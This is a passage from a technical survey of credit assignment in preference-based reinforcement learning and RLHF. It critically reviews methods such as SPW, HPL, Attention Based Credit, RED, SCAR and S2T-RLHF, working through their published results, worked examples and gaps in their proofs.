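| Box close | 1.6 ± 4 | 16.8 ± 20 | 46.8 ± 15 | 2.0 ± 3 | 25.6 ± 18 | 41.2 ± 15 |
| Sweep | 40.4 ± 29 | 46.4 ± 14 | 50.0 ± 16 | 23.2 ± 13 | 28.4 ± 13 | 74.8 ± 12 |
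| Sweep into | 32.4 ± 14 | 54.8 ± 13 | 57.6 ± 13 | 24.8 ± 11 | 56.0 ± 7 | 64.4 ± 17 |
| Handle pull | 30.0 ± 14 | 61.2 ± 5 | 53.2 ± 11 | 27.4 ± 11 | 65.4 ± 5 | 59.0 ± 6 |
| Dial turn | 34.0 ± 15 | 44.8 ± 13 | 46.4 ± 6 | 44.0 ± 13 | 50.4 ± 11 | 48.4 ± 6 |
| Drawer open | 92.4 ± 8 | 80.0 ± 14 | 99.2 ± 1 | 94.8 ± 7 | 90.0 ± 12 | 100.0 ± 0 |
| Lever pull | 98.0 ± 2 | 94.8 ± 5 | 98.4 ± 2 | 95.2 ± 4 | 93.2 ± 10 | 98.4 ± 3 |
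| **Mean** | 45.2 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 68.7 |

SPW had the highest score of the six methods on six tasks at each budget. The largest gain was on box close, where the standard model almost always failed. LiRE scored highest on handle pull at both budgets. SPW's score on that task with 100 labels is 53.2% in the main results but 50.4% in a later table of the same paper.

Results vary widely across seeds. Doubling the labels lowered the standard model's average, and its success rate on sweep fell from 40% to 23%. Gao and colleagues write that SPW consistently improves with more labels, but its score on box close fell from 46.8% to 41.2%. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, name similar problems, unstable training and high variance, as weaknesses of some existing offline methods.

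Welch's t-test compares two averages while allowing for different spreads. Based on the published figures, the difference between SPW and the standard model is significant at the 5% level on three tasks with 100 labels and on five with 200. SPW's lead over LiRE is significant on two tasks with 100 labels (box close and drawer open) and on one with 200 (sweep). With five seeds, the test can miss real differences. At least one published spread must also be wrong, because OPRL's success rate on lever pull has a mean of 98.8% and a standard deviation of 12.5 points, which is impossible for a rate that cannot exceed 100%.

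SPW combined with OPRL clearly beat the standard model on peg unplug and sweep into. Combining SPW with LiRE gave worse results than either method alone. Gao and colleagues suspect that the weights made the gap between preferred and rejected segments explode, because LiRE's linear formula puts no limit on it.

### Separating the weights from the demonstration

SPW receives an expert demonstration that the other five methods do not, so its lead could come from the extra information rather than from how it divides credit. Gao and colleagues therefore adapted three existing ways of using a demonstration to the offline setting. BC-P trains the policy to imitate the expert, then continues with the standard preference method. R-P trains the reward network to give high rewards near the demonstration, then refines it with the preference labels. D-REX adds artificial labels that rank the expert's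 behaviour above ordinary behaviour.

With 100 labels, SPW averaged 62.1% success over the eight tasks, compared with 45.2% for the standard model without a demonstration. BC-P, R-P and D-REX, which did have a demonstration, averaged 41.5%, 30.0% and 47.2%, so merely having one did not help much. But Gao and colleagues built these three versions themselves, and poor adaptation could also explain the low scores.

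The demonstration alone also had some value. Pure imitation solved box close 17.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the standard model. SEABO, a method that rewards an agent for staying close to the demonstration, reached 54.4% on sweep without any labels, slightly more than SPW with 100 labels. On most other tasks, both methods did much worse than SPW.

A closer control keeps the demonstration and the weights but uses the weights in Hindsight PRIOR's penalty instead of in the preference model. On the three tasks that Gao and colleagues tried, this version averaged 34.9% with 100 labels, against 34.8% for the standard model. With 200 labels it averaged 36.0%, against 31.5% for the standard model and 60.7% for SPW. The same weights thus produced a large gain in the preference model and little or none in the penalty, though a different penalty strength might have done better.

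With 200 labels, a temperature τ of 0.7 worked best, and success rates declined as τ grew towards infinity, where all the weights are equal. This shows that uneven weights beat even ones, but not that the weights should be based on similarity to an expert, because equal weights also remove all information from the demonstration. A control that took the weights from a recording of a different task would keep them uneven while removing the information about this task.

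Gao and colleagues say that with infinite τ their method becomes the standard model. Strictly, the return is also divided by the number of steps, so the learned rewards have to be larger by that factor to fit the same labels. This doesn't change the optimal policies, but it can change how training proceeds.

### Labels from people

Gao and colleagues also tested SPW on human judgments. Experienced annotators labelled 200 pairs for each of two tasks, box close and sweep into. On box close, SPW succeeded in 56.4% of attempts, compared with 19.2% for Preference Transformer and 2.0% for D-REX. On sweep into, SPW succeeded in 70.0%, compared with 39.2% for Preference Transformer and 40.4% for D-REX. Gao and colleagues think SPW did well because a few key states drive human preferences.

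The experiment cannot confirm that, because it did not include the standard unweighted model. We also cannot compare the numbers directly with the 41.2% and 64.4% that SPW reached with synthetic labels and the same budget, because the annotators compared segments from policies of different quality rather than random samples. Such pairs are probably easier to judge.

### Which reward the policy maximises

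A step's SPW weight depends on the other steps in its segment, and Gao and colleagues define weights only for labelled segments. IQL trains on the whole dataset, most of which is outside the labelled segments, so the policy must be learning from the unweighted reward r̂(s, a). The same mismatch exaggerated the rewards of low-weight steps ninefold in the earlier example with steps u and v.

The plotted rewards show no such exaggeration. They are high at the heavily weighted steps, which resemble the demonstration. This is probably because training stopped far short of an exact fit, while those steps still had the larger learned rewards. In these tasks, expert-like steps also tend to have high true rewards, so the uneven updates happen to go in the right direction. If this explanation is right, the gain depends on the demonstration picking out steps with a high true reward, and it could shrink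 with much longer training or with many more labels than the 200 at which the experiments stop.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward network's input and uses no importance weights or penalty. It starts from the idea that people judge actions by how they turned out. For example, buying a lottery ticket looks clever in a clip that ends with a win, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action must give credit to buying tickets in general.

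They illustrate this problem with a small gambling task. A risky action leads to a good state with probability 0.1 and to a bad one with probability 0.9. A safe action always leads to a neutral state and is the better choice. Of the four labels in the dataset, two rank a winning gamble above the safe action, one ranks a winning gamble above a losing one, and one ranks the safe action above a losing gamble. The gamble wins in three of the five labelled segments that contain it, far more often than its true probability of 0.1.

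From the first update, the standard model gives the gamble, which is the wrong choice, a higher reward than the safe action. If all rewards start at zero, each label raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment by 0.5 and lowers the reward of every step in the other by 0.5. Of the four labels, two prefer the gamble to the safe action, one prefers the safe action, and one compares two gambles, which has no net effect. In total, the gamble's reward rises by 0.5 and the safe action's falls by 0.5.

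HPL instead fits a reward r(s, a | future), where the future is the next k steps of the segment. These rewards go into the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and every step counts equally in the sum. Before policy training, HPL averages the reward over the futures that are likely to follow from the state and action:

r(s, a) = average over likely futures of r(s, a | future).

The result depends only on the current state and action, so an ordinary offline algorithm can use it.

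The averaging moves the credit. Suppose the network learns a reward of +1 for gambling before a win and −1 for gambling before a loss. Averaged over the labelled segments, the gamble's reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2. Averaged with the real frequencies, taken from the unlabelled data, it is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. The labels are the same in both cases, but the gamble no longer gets credit for wins that the labelled pairs happened to contain.

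### How HPL represents the future

A stretch of future states and actions contains too many numbers to average over directly, so HPL compresses it with a variational auto-encoder, a model that learns to turn data into a short code and back. An encoder maps the next k steps to the code, and a decoder reconstructs those steps from the code and the current state and action. A third network, the prior, learns to predict which codes are likely given only the current state and action. HPL trains all three on the unlabelled data before any reward learning.

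The encoder is a transformer in which each step can attend only to itself and later steps, the reverse of the usual arrangement. During reward learning, the reward network receives the code of what actually happened. To label the dataset, HPL draws 20 codes from the prior for each step and averages the 20 resulting rewards. By default, HPL looks five steps ahead.

Lin and colleagues' Diaster works similarly but averages over histories, and the guarantee has a similar limit. If the prior is accurate, HPL's averaged rewards have the same expected total as the future-dependent ones for the policies that produced the data, but this may not hold for a new policy. For example, if the robots in the dataset reach for a handle correctly but usually let it slip, reaching gets a low reward because the future that follows is mostly bad, even though a policy with a firmer grip would benefit from reaching.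 Offline algorithms reduce this problem by keeping the new policy close to the data, but they do not eliminate it.

### The gambling test and the benchmarks

Gao, Fang and colleagues trained both models on the gambling task with 500 random seeds. Both models predicted every label correctly in every run, but the standard model gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action in almost half of the runs, while HPL consistently gave the safe action the higher reward. They point out that an agent trained on the standard reward could still find the right policy, since a low enough reward for the bad state would offset the gamble's higher reward.

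The benchmark comparison covers twelve datasets. For the locomotion and robot-hand tasks, people provided the labels by comparing three-second clips of 100 steps. The locomotion annotators were told to rate unstable landings or near-falls lower even if the robot had travelled further, so one event could decide a comparison. Each locomotion dataset had 500 or 100 labels. The MetaWorld tasks used 500 scripted labels.

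The scores below are for policies trained with AWAC, another offline algorithm. Gao, Fang and colleagues consider it a more thorough test of the reward than IQL, because AWAC's value estimates depend on the current policy. In the first two rows, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The third row gives success rates in per cent. Each figure is an average over four datasets.

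| Task group | Standard model | Preference Transformer | IPL | Imitating preferred segments | HPL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 64.2 | 79.1 | 45.1 | 9.2 | 89.7 | 99.7 |
| Robot hand | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 41.3 |
| MetaWorld | 55 | 35 | 50 | 30 | 64 | not reported |

HPL had the highest average in each group, though not on every dataset. The standard model beat HPL on one MetaWorld task (button press, 78% against 69%), and IPL did so on another. HPL's lead on the robot hand came almost entirely from two datasets in which the hand turns a pen. Imitating the preferred segments also beat all the other methods there.

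With IQL, HPL's gain on one of the pen datasets was the largest in the paper. On this dataset of 25 human demonstrations, HPL scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the standard model and 78.5 for the true reward. On one walking dataset, the standard model scored higher than HPL, 69.5 to 64.1.

*Preference Transformer* did better than the standard model on locomotion and worse on MetaWorld. Its MetaWorld average was also lower in SPW's experiments, at 34% against 45% with 100 labels. One possible reason is that people's judgments of locomotion depend on context, which a history-dependent reward can represent, whereas a scripted labeller adds up rewards that depend only on the current step. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differ in other ways. HPL improved on the standard model with both human and scripted labels.

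### How much the implementation matters

Gao, Fang and colleagues reimplemented the standard model and also listed its published scores. On one hopping dataset, the standard model scored 11.6 in the results reported with Preference Transformer and 64.3 in their reimplementation, while HPL scored 83.0. The gap between the two standard-model scores was almost three times HPL's lead over the higher one.

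They attribute such differences to design choices such as reward scaling. Another choice was where to set the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. In the two locomotion tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the researchers suspected that negative rewards encourage the policy to end it early. They therefore added a final layer that replaces negative rewards with zero to the standard model, Preference Transformer and HPL. Without this layer, performance fell severely in some tasks. They acknowledge that the layer builds in an assumption that may not match the true reward.

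The locomotion datasets come from D4RL, which the SPW paper avoided as a poor test of learned rewards, so HPL's scores on them are weak evidence about its credit assignment.

### What the HPL ablations separate

HPL averages 20 rewards for every step, which can help simply by reducing noise. To test whether this explains HPL's advantage, Gao, Fang and colleagues trained 5 or 20 copies of the standard model from different starting points and averaged their outputs. These ensembles still did worse than HPL, which is evidence against noise reduction as the main explanation.

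The researchers also varied k, which sets how far ahead the encoder looks. As k approaches zero, the reward has no information about the future and HPL reduces to the standard model. Success rates on MetaWorld generally rose as k increased, then fluctuated or fell, which the researchers suspect is because the auto-encoder cannot represent long futures accurately. The gain from looking ahead supports their account of credit, although a longer view also gives the reward network more input.

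Another experiment varied the share of unlabelled data used from 10% to 100%, and a further one varied the number of labels from 100 to 1,000. HPL beat the standard model in almost every setting. But the unlabelled data train both the auto-encoder and the policy, so reducing them affects both. Training the auto-encoder on only the labelled segments, while leaving the policy's data unchanged, would show how much of the gain comes from learning the real frequencies of outcomes.

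The closest the paper comes to this is a set of tasks in which the labelled and unlabelled data come from policies of different quality. HPL did better than the other methods on most of them, and its performance rose faster and varied less during training. In these tasks, the labelled segments misrepresent what usually follows an action, as in the gambling example, so the averaging should give HPL an advantage.

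## Language-model experiments that spread one score over many tokens

The same problem arises when people judge text. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Usually, people compare two whole responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry formula, to score each response. PPO then trains the language model on that score, which arrives only after the last token. A penalty on each token discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

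In most of the experiments below, the reward model is fully trained before its score is divided among tokens. A bad division can therefore mislead the policy but cannot corrupt the reward model, whereas Verma and Metcalf's penalty could. Text also has the advantage that its state contains the whole history, so a reward that depends on earlier tokens is still Markovian, and the optimal division in *RUDDER* no longer conflicts with the Markov requirement. The numerical examples in this section are new calculations from the published formulas.

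### Attention Based Credit

The simplest source of importance weights is the reward model itself, which is usually a transformer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the attention weights behind its final prediction, using only the last layer and averaging over that layer's parallel sets of weights. They rescaled the weights so that those of the generated tokens add up to one. If the response has a score of r, the reward of token t is

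β · αₜ · r, plus (1 − β) · r if t is the last token,

where αₜ is the token's weight and β, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. For a score of 4 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, setting β = 1 gives rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8. Setting β = 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 3.4. The division costs almost nothing, because the reward model computes the attention weights anyway.

Chan and colleagues argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a case of potential-based shaping. Their potential for an unfinished response is the final score r multiplied by the total attention weight of the tokens so far. But both numbers depend on how the response ends. If the tokens so far will have 20% of the attention, the potential is 0.6 when the final score is 3 and −0.4 when it is −2. A potential must have a single value in each state, so the shaping theorem does not apply. The potential also equals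 r instead of zero at the end of the response, so the added terms do not cancel.

A simpler argument shows that the best policy does not change. The shares add up to the score and there is no discounting, so every response earns the same total as before and the two reward schemes are return-equivalent. This argument also covers β = 1, which the published proof leaves out, but it requires the weights to be rescaled to add up to one. If they were not rescaled and the shares were added to the end score, as in the paper's basic formula, a response with a score of 3 and weights adding up to 0.2 would earn 3.6, while one with a score of 2.5 and weights adding up to 1 would earn 5. The worse response would earn more, even though the algebra of the proof would be the same.

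Even if spreading the score leaves the best policy unchanged, training may not move towards it. PPO evaluates each token using the rewards from that token onwards, which is correct if later choices cannot change earlier rewards. Here, later tokens can change earlier rewards by shifting the attention weights. Suppose the second and last token of a response can be either *a*, which leads to a score of 3 with 90% of the attention on the first token, or *b*, which leads to a score of 1 with 10% of the attention there. The second token's reward is 0.3 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, so PPO favours *b*, the worse choice. With β = 0.5, the rewards become 1.65 and 0.95, and PPO favours *a*. Mixing in the end score is therefore a safeguard as well as a tuning option. However, the attention weights in this example are extreme, and reward rose steadily when Chan and colleagues raised β on their smallest task.

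### Three tasks and a uniform baseline

The smallest task was to write positive film reviews with GPT-2, a small, early language model. The score came from a sentiment classifier, not from human preferences. The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter policy and a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The third was to give helpful answers to single questions, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

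Within each task, Chan and colleagues kept the total score and the PPO settings the same and changed only how they divided the score among tokens. The table gives the average score over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Attention | Score at the end | Uniform shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
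| Helpful answers | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On the reviews, attention clearly beat both alternatives and reached standard training's highest reward in fewer than half the steps. On the summaries, the intervals overlap. On the helpful answers, uniform shares alone brought 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained over the end score, so most of the benefit came from spreading the score at all rather than from the attention weights.

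Response length seems to explain some of this. When Chan and colleagues lengthened the reviews in four steps, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, training on the end score became unstable and many runs collapsed. Every method that spread the score, including the uniform one, stayed stable. They had not searched widely for better settings, so careful tuning might have stabilized the standard method.

They also tried attention weights from the language model writing the review instead of from the reward model. This did slightly better than uniform shares and about as well as giving the score only at the end, so the writing model's attention helped little. These experiments measured results with the reward model's own score, which the policy was trained to raise. For the helpful answers, another language model also judged the responses, and it preferred the attention-trained model's response to the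 standard model's in 69% of cases. It did not compare attention with uniform shares.

### RED: the change in the score after each token

A reward model can score an unfinished response too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give each token the difference that it makes to that score:

share of token t = score(prompt, tokens 1 to t) − score(prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1).

If the score is 0.5 for the prompt alone and 1.1, 0.9 and 2.0 after the first, second and third tokens, the tokens' shares are 0.6, −0.2 and 1.1. They add up to 1.5, the final score minus the prompt's score. Subtracting the prompt's score leaves the best policy the same because the policy cannot change the prompt.

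RED has the guarantee that the proof for attention weights lacks. The score of an unfinished response depends only on the tokens written so far, so it is a valid potential, and the shares are exactly what potential-based shaping would add to the end score. Later tokens also cannot change earlier shares, so PPO can safely ignore past rewards. Li and colleagues describe their reward as non-Markovian because it uses the previous state, but the current state includes all the earlier text, so the reward is Markovian.

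RUDDER and RED both credit each step with the difference between successive predictions, but RUDDER trains its network to predict the total after every step. RED's reward model has learned only from complete responses, so its scores for partial ones may be unreliable. Errors in these scores, like errors in RUDDER's predictions, misplace credit without changing the total.

Li and colleagues compared RED with standard PPO and with Attention Based Credit on question answering and summarisation, starting from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the reward model's average score. The last two columns show the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model minus the percentage in which it preferred the starting model.

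| Task and starting model | PPO | Attention | RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
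| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | not tested | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED had the highest reward-model score in every row. The margin in GPT-4's judgments rose clearly in three rows and barely moved or fell slightly in the other three, including two of the three question-answering rows. So higher reward-model scores did not reliably mean that an independent judge liked the responses better.

Attention Based Credit scored below standard PPO in all four rows where it appears, which contradicts the results originally reported for it. Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights do not capture what drives the reward model's score. The models, data and training code also differed from those in the original experiments.

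In a further test, RED separately divided two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, with less consistent results. With one way of combining the scores, RED lowered the LLaMA3 model's average helpfulness from 14.87 to 14.24. With another training algorithm, it raised helpfulness but also raised the harm score from 0.85 to 2.05.

Li and colleagues also tested RED with inaccurate credit by adding random noise to each token's share, up to the size of the normal variation between shares, and correcting the total at the last token. RED still beat the end score alone, so it tolerates random errors, which average out over many responses. Because the experiment had no uniform version, it leaves open whether the original shares were right or whether uniform shares would have done worse.

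### SCAR: credit that can be negative

RED credits tokens in the order in which the model wrote them, so a word such as "not", whose effect depends on the next word, gets its share before the next word is written. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It treats the parts of a response as the team, and the value of any subset is the reward model's score for a text that contains only those parts, with blanks in place of the others. Each part's share is the average change in score when it joins, over all orders in which the parts could join.

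Suppose the reward model scores "not" at −0.5, "good" at 2 and "bad" at −2 alone, and scores "not good" at −2 and "not bad" at 1. In the response "not good", "good" contributes 2 if it is added first and −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 if it is added second. Its share is the average, 0.25, and "not" gets the remaining −2.25. The table compares this division with the others, assuming a prompt score of 0 and attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

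| Method | "not" in "not good" | "good" | "not" in "not bad" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| RED | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| SCAR | −2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The Shapley value attributes the low score of "not good" to "not", which is a reasonable account of the finished text but creates the wrong incentive when choosing the second word. After "not", the word "good" earns 0.25 and "bad" earns −0.25, although "not bad" scores much higher than "not good". The first word's share reflects this difference, but PPO ignores that share when it evaluates the second word. RED gives the correct incentive, with shares of −1.5 for "good" and 1.5 for "bad". Like Attention Based Credit, SCAR can mix in the end score, which weakens the wrong incentive.

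Cao and colleagues prove that their shares leave the best policy unchanged. The proof relies on Shapley values always adding up to the total, and it again assumes no discounting. They set the value of an empty response to zero. If the reward model would give a blank response some other score, their method spreads that score evenly over all the parts, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point shifts every share by the same amount.

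An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, which means over a million scores for 20 parts. Cao and colleagues therefore approximated it with the Owen value, which groups the parts and treats each distant group as a single block. The number of scores then grows only with the square of the number of parts. They also used larger parts for longer responses, with single tokens for the shortest, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for the longest.

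SCAR had a higher final score than every baseline on three tasks similar to those of Chan and colleagues. The table gives averages over five seeds on held-out test prompts.

| Task | Score at the end | Uniform shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

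Language models acting as judges also preferred SCAR, but by less than its reward-model scores suggest. It won 61% of comparisons with standard training on summaries and 56% on helpful answers. Against Attention Based Credit, it won 60% and 55%. SCAR's score on the summaries was 2.7 times that of standard training, so much of the gain in score apparently came from features that had less effect on the judges' choices.

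The extra scoring takes time. Cao and colleagues plotted reward against hours of computing on the summarisation task, using one run of each method. SCAR with phrases did best, while SCAR with single tokens fell behind Attention Based Credit. They reported difficulty reproducing the earlier summarisation results, and switched to different code and a smaller model for that task.

### Rewards learned for phrases

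An experimenter can train the reward model to reward parts of a response from the start, instead of dividing a finished score. This is closest to the robot experiments, where one judgment has to produce a reward for each step. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut each response into phrases in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They call these phrases segments, but they are not the clips that a labeller compares.

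The language model's uncertainty determines where each response is divided into phrases. The next token is usually easier to predict in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, so a new phrase begins wherever the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) exceeds 1.75. The reward model gives each phrase a reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the average phrase rewards of the two responses. During policy training, each phrase's reward is split evenly among its tokens.

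The phrase rewards don't have to add up to a fixed score, and a phrase can have a negative reward next to positive ones. But the reward model learned from averages, while the policy maximises the sum of the phrase rewards, which can favour longer responses. Ten phrases with a reward of 0.5 each add up to 5, while five phrases with 0.8 each add up to only 4 despite their higher average. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the typical reward for each relative position in the response and dividing by the typical spread, so that an average phrase adds nothing. Above-average phrases still add up, so some preference for longer responses remains.

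The researchers trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test questions, after correcting for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user requests, also judged by a language model.

| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
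| No further training | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Phrase | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 |

Phrases did best on both tests. Sentences and tokens each beat the whole response on one test and did worse than it on the other, so finer credit did not always help. Phrases also did best on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with two other starting models, beating the next best unit by 1 to 5 points.

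The adjustment for position mattered more than the choice of unit. Without it, the phrase method had a 19.6% win rate on AlpacaEval, 11 points lower than with it and well below training on whole responses. Part of the gain therefore depends on scaling the rewards correctly at each point in a response.

Two hybrids help separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of how the policy receives its rewards. When Yin and colleagues used the phrase rewards only to calculate one score at the end, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The gain therefore came from delivering the rewards along the way rather than from a more accurate total. When they used an ordinary reward model to score phrases, the win rate was 14.4%, worse than the untrained starting point, and the answers shrank to about a third of their usual length. This result is a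 reason for caution about methods that rely on scores for unfinished text. However, if the hybrid used each partial score directly as a phrase's reward, it counted the early phrases many times, which RED avoids by taking differences.

### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

People who judge a response are more likely to react to a sentence than to a single token. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that very fine-grained credit mostly spreads the reward model's noise. Their method divides the score among sentences and then makes limited adjustments among the tokens in each sentence.

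To estimate how much a sentence matters, the method deletes up to three of its words, one at a time, and records how the response's score and the sentence's numerical representation change. A regression on these changes produces an influence vector, the direction in which a change of meaning would raise the score. Because each sentence has at most three observations, the regression's bias toward small values determines much of the result. A bargaining formula then converts the vectors into positive shares that add up to one.

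When the influence vectors of two sentences are at right angles, the formula gives each sentence a share proportional to the length of its vector. Lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%. The length measures how strongly a sentence affects the score, regardless of whether it helps or harms. A damaging sentence in a good response can therefore get the largest reward. Verma and Metcalf's method has the same one-sign problem, and Chan and colleagues list it as a limitation of attention weights as well.

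Within each sentence, a small network gives the tokens weights that add up to one. It trains together with the policy on the policy's objective, which doesn't identify the tokens that people cared about. As written in the paper, the loss for a response that did better than expected falls when the network moves weight to tokens that the policy already assigned high probability.

In practice, S2T-RLHF doesn't hand out the shares as rewards. It calculates one advantage for the whole response, the score minus what the policy was expected to achieve, and multiplies it at each token by

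(1 − λ) + λ · clip(weight of the token / average weight),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and clip cuts off extreme ratios. The cut-off breaks the conservation of the total. Take four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their ratios are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With a limit of 2 and λ = 0.5, the multipliers are 1.5 and three times 0.7, which add up to 3.6 instead of 4.

Scaling the updates also differs from dividing the reward, and the proof of return-equivalence does not cover it. Suppose a token leads to an advantage of +3 half the time and −1 the other half, so it is a good choice on average. If its multiplier is 0.2 in the good cases and 1.8 in the bad ones, the average signal is −0.6 and training discourages the token. Limits on the multipliers make such reversals rarer.

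Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results of different training methods. S2T-RLHF won 53% of its comparisons with standard training and lost 37%. It won 48% against SCAR and lost 43%, but its lead over SCAR shrank to under 2 points with a larger reward model as judge. S2T-RLHF also beat versions of itself with only the sentence stage or only the token stage. The sentence-only version was furthest behind with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but the token-only version was furthest behind with the reward model, so which stage appears to matter more depends on the judge.

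S2T-RLHF reached the highest final reward but also drifted furthest from the reference model. On both measures, the full method ranked first, followed by token-only, sentence-only and standard training. The higher reward may therefore come partly from the greater drift. Chan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity for Attention Based Credit by plotting reward against drift, and found a higher reward at almost every amount of drift. In tests with higher learning rates, the token-only version was more likely to become unstable early on, which supports the case for starting from sentences.

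### When signals from the model itself become uninformative

Other methods compute token weights from the language model being trained, without a reward model. One signal is surprisal, which is high for tokens the model considered unlikely. Another is entropy reduction, which is high for tokens after which the model is much more certain about what comes next. A third is divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability for a token has moved from the original model's. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that these signals can stop working with a common memory-saving technique.

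Many researchers freeze the original model and train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters. Because the adapted model stays close to the original, its surprisal and entropy reflect almost entirely what was difficult for the original model to predict, and little of what training has changed. Divergence measures the change directly, but the change is tiny at every token.

The weights have to add up to one, so the method adds a small constant to each signal, which prevents division by zero, and then divides by the total for the response. Suppose three tokens have signals of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. With a constant of 0.01, the weights are 0.330, 0.333 and 0.337, which is practically uniform. With no constant, they are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, so differences that may be meaningless determine the credit. In the worst case, a few tokens get nearly all the credit for reasons unrelated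 to the task. Lafuente-Mercado suggests monitoring the effective share of tokens, 1/(T · Σ wₜ²), where T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the weight of token t. This share is 1 for uniform weights and 0.02 if two tokens out of 100 split all the credit equally.

ARCA weights each token by how much the adapter changes the model's internal representation at that position, measured by running the model with and without the adapter. These weights vary between tokens as long as the adapter has a measurable effect. They reflect where training has changed the model, which may not be where a response succeeded or failed. ARCA was competitive with the other weightings in seven runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer and no preferences are involved. These runs tested on a small scale whether the signal survives, and they don't show that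 ARCA speeds up learning.

By this argument, an experiment that finds no benefit from token weights over uniform ones may have tested weights that were effectively uniform. This concern applies less to Attention Based Credit, because its weights come from a separate reward model.

### One rating for a whole conversation

In the experiments above, the shares come from a model. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (2024) is a rare exception that uses listeners' non-verbal reactions, such as their facial expressions, to guide the division. It learns a reward for each turn from a single human rating of an entire conversation, and the turn rewards should add up to that rating, as in randomized return decomposition. The resulting reward model needs only the text. In human ratings, the dialogue agent trained on these rewards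 improved on the baselines across several qualities of conversation.

Unlike a comparison, a rating gives an observed total to divide among the turns. The non-verbal signal also comes from the person who gave the rating, at the time of the turn, so it can contain information that attention weights cannot. But a listener may smile out of politeness or react to something said several turns earlier.

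### Conservation, blame and the uniform baseline

The token methods differ in what they guarantee, and also in whether anyone has tested them against an even division.

| Method | Do the shares add up to the score? | Can a good response contain blame? | Result against even credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | Yes | No | Ahead on reviews and slightly on answers; no clear difference on summaries |
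| RED | Yes, apart from the prompt's score | Yes | No uniform version among the baselines |
| SCAR | Yes | Yes | Ahead on all three tasks |
| Phrase rewards | No fixed score to divide | Yes | No uniform version among the baselines |
| S2T-RLHF | Only before the cut-off | No | Ahead of standard training, which applies one advantage to all tokens |
| ARCA | The weights add up to one, but they scale updates | No | Competitive |

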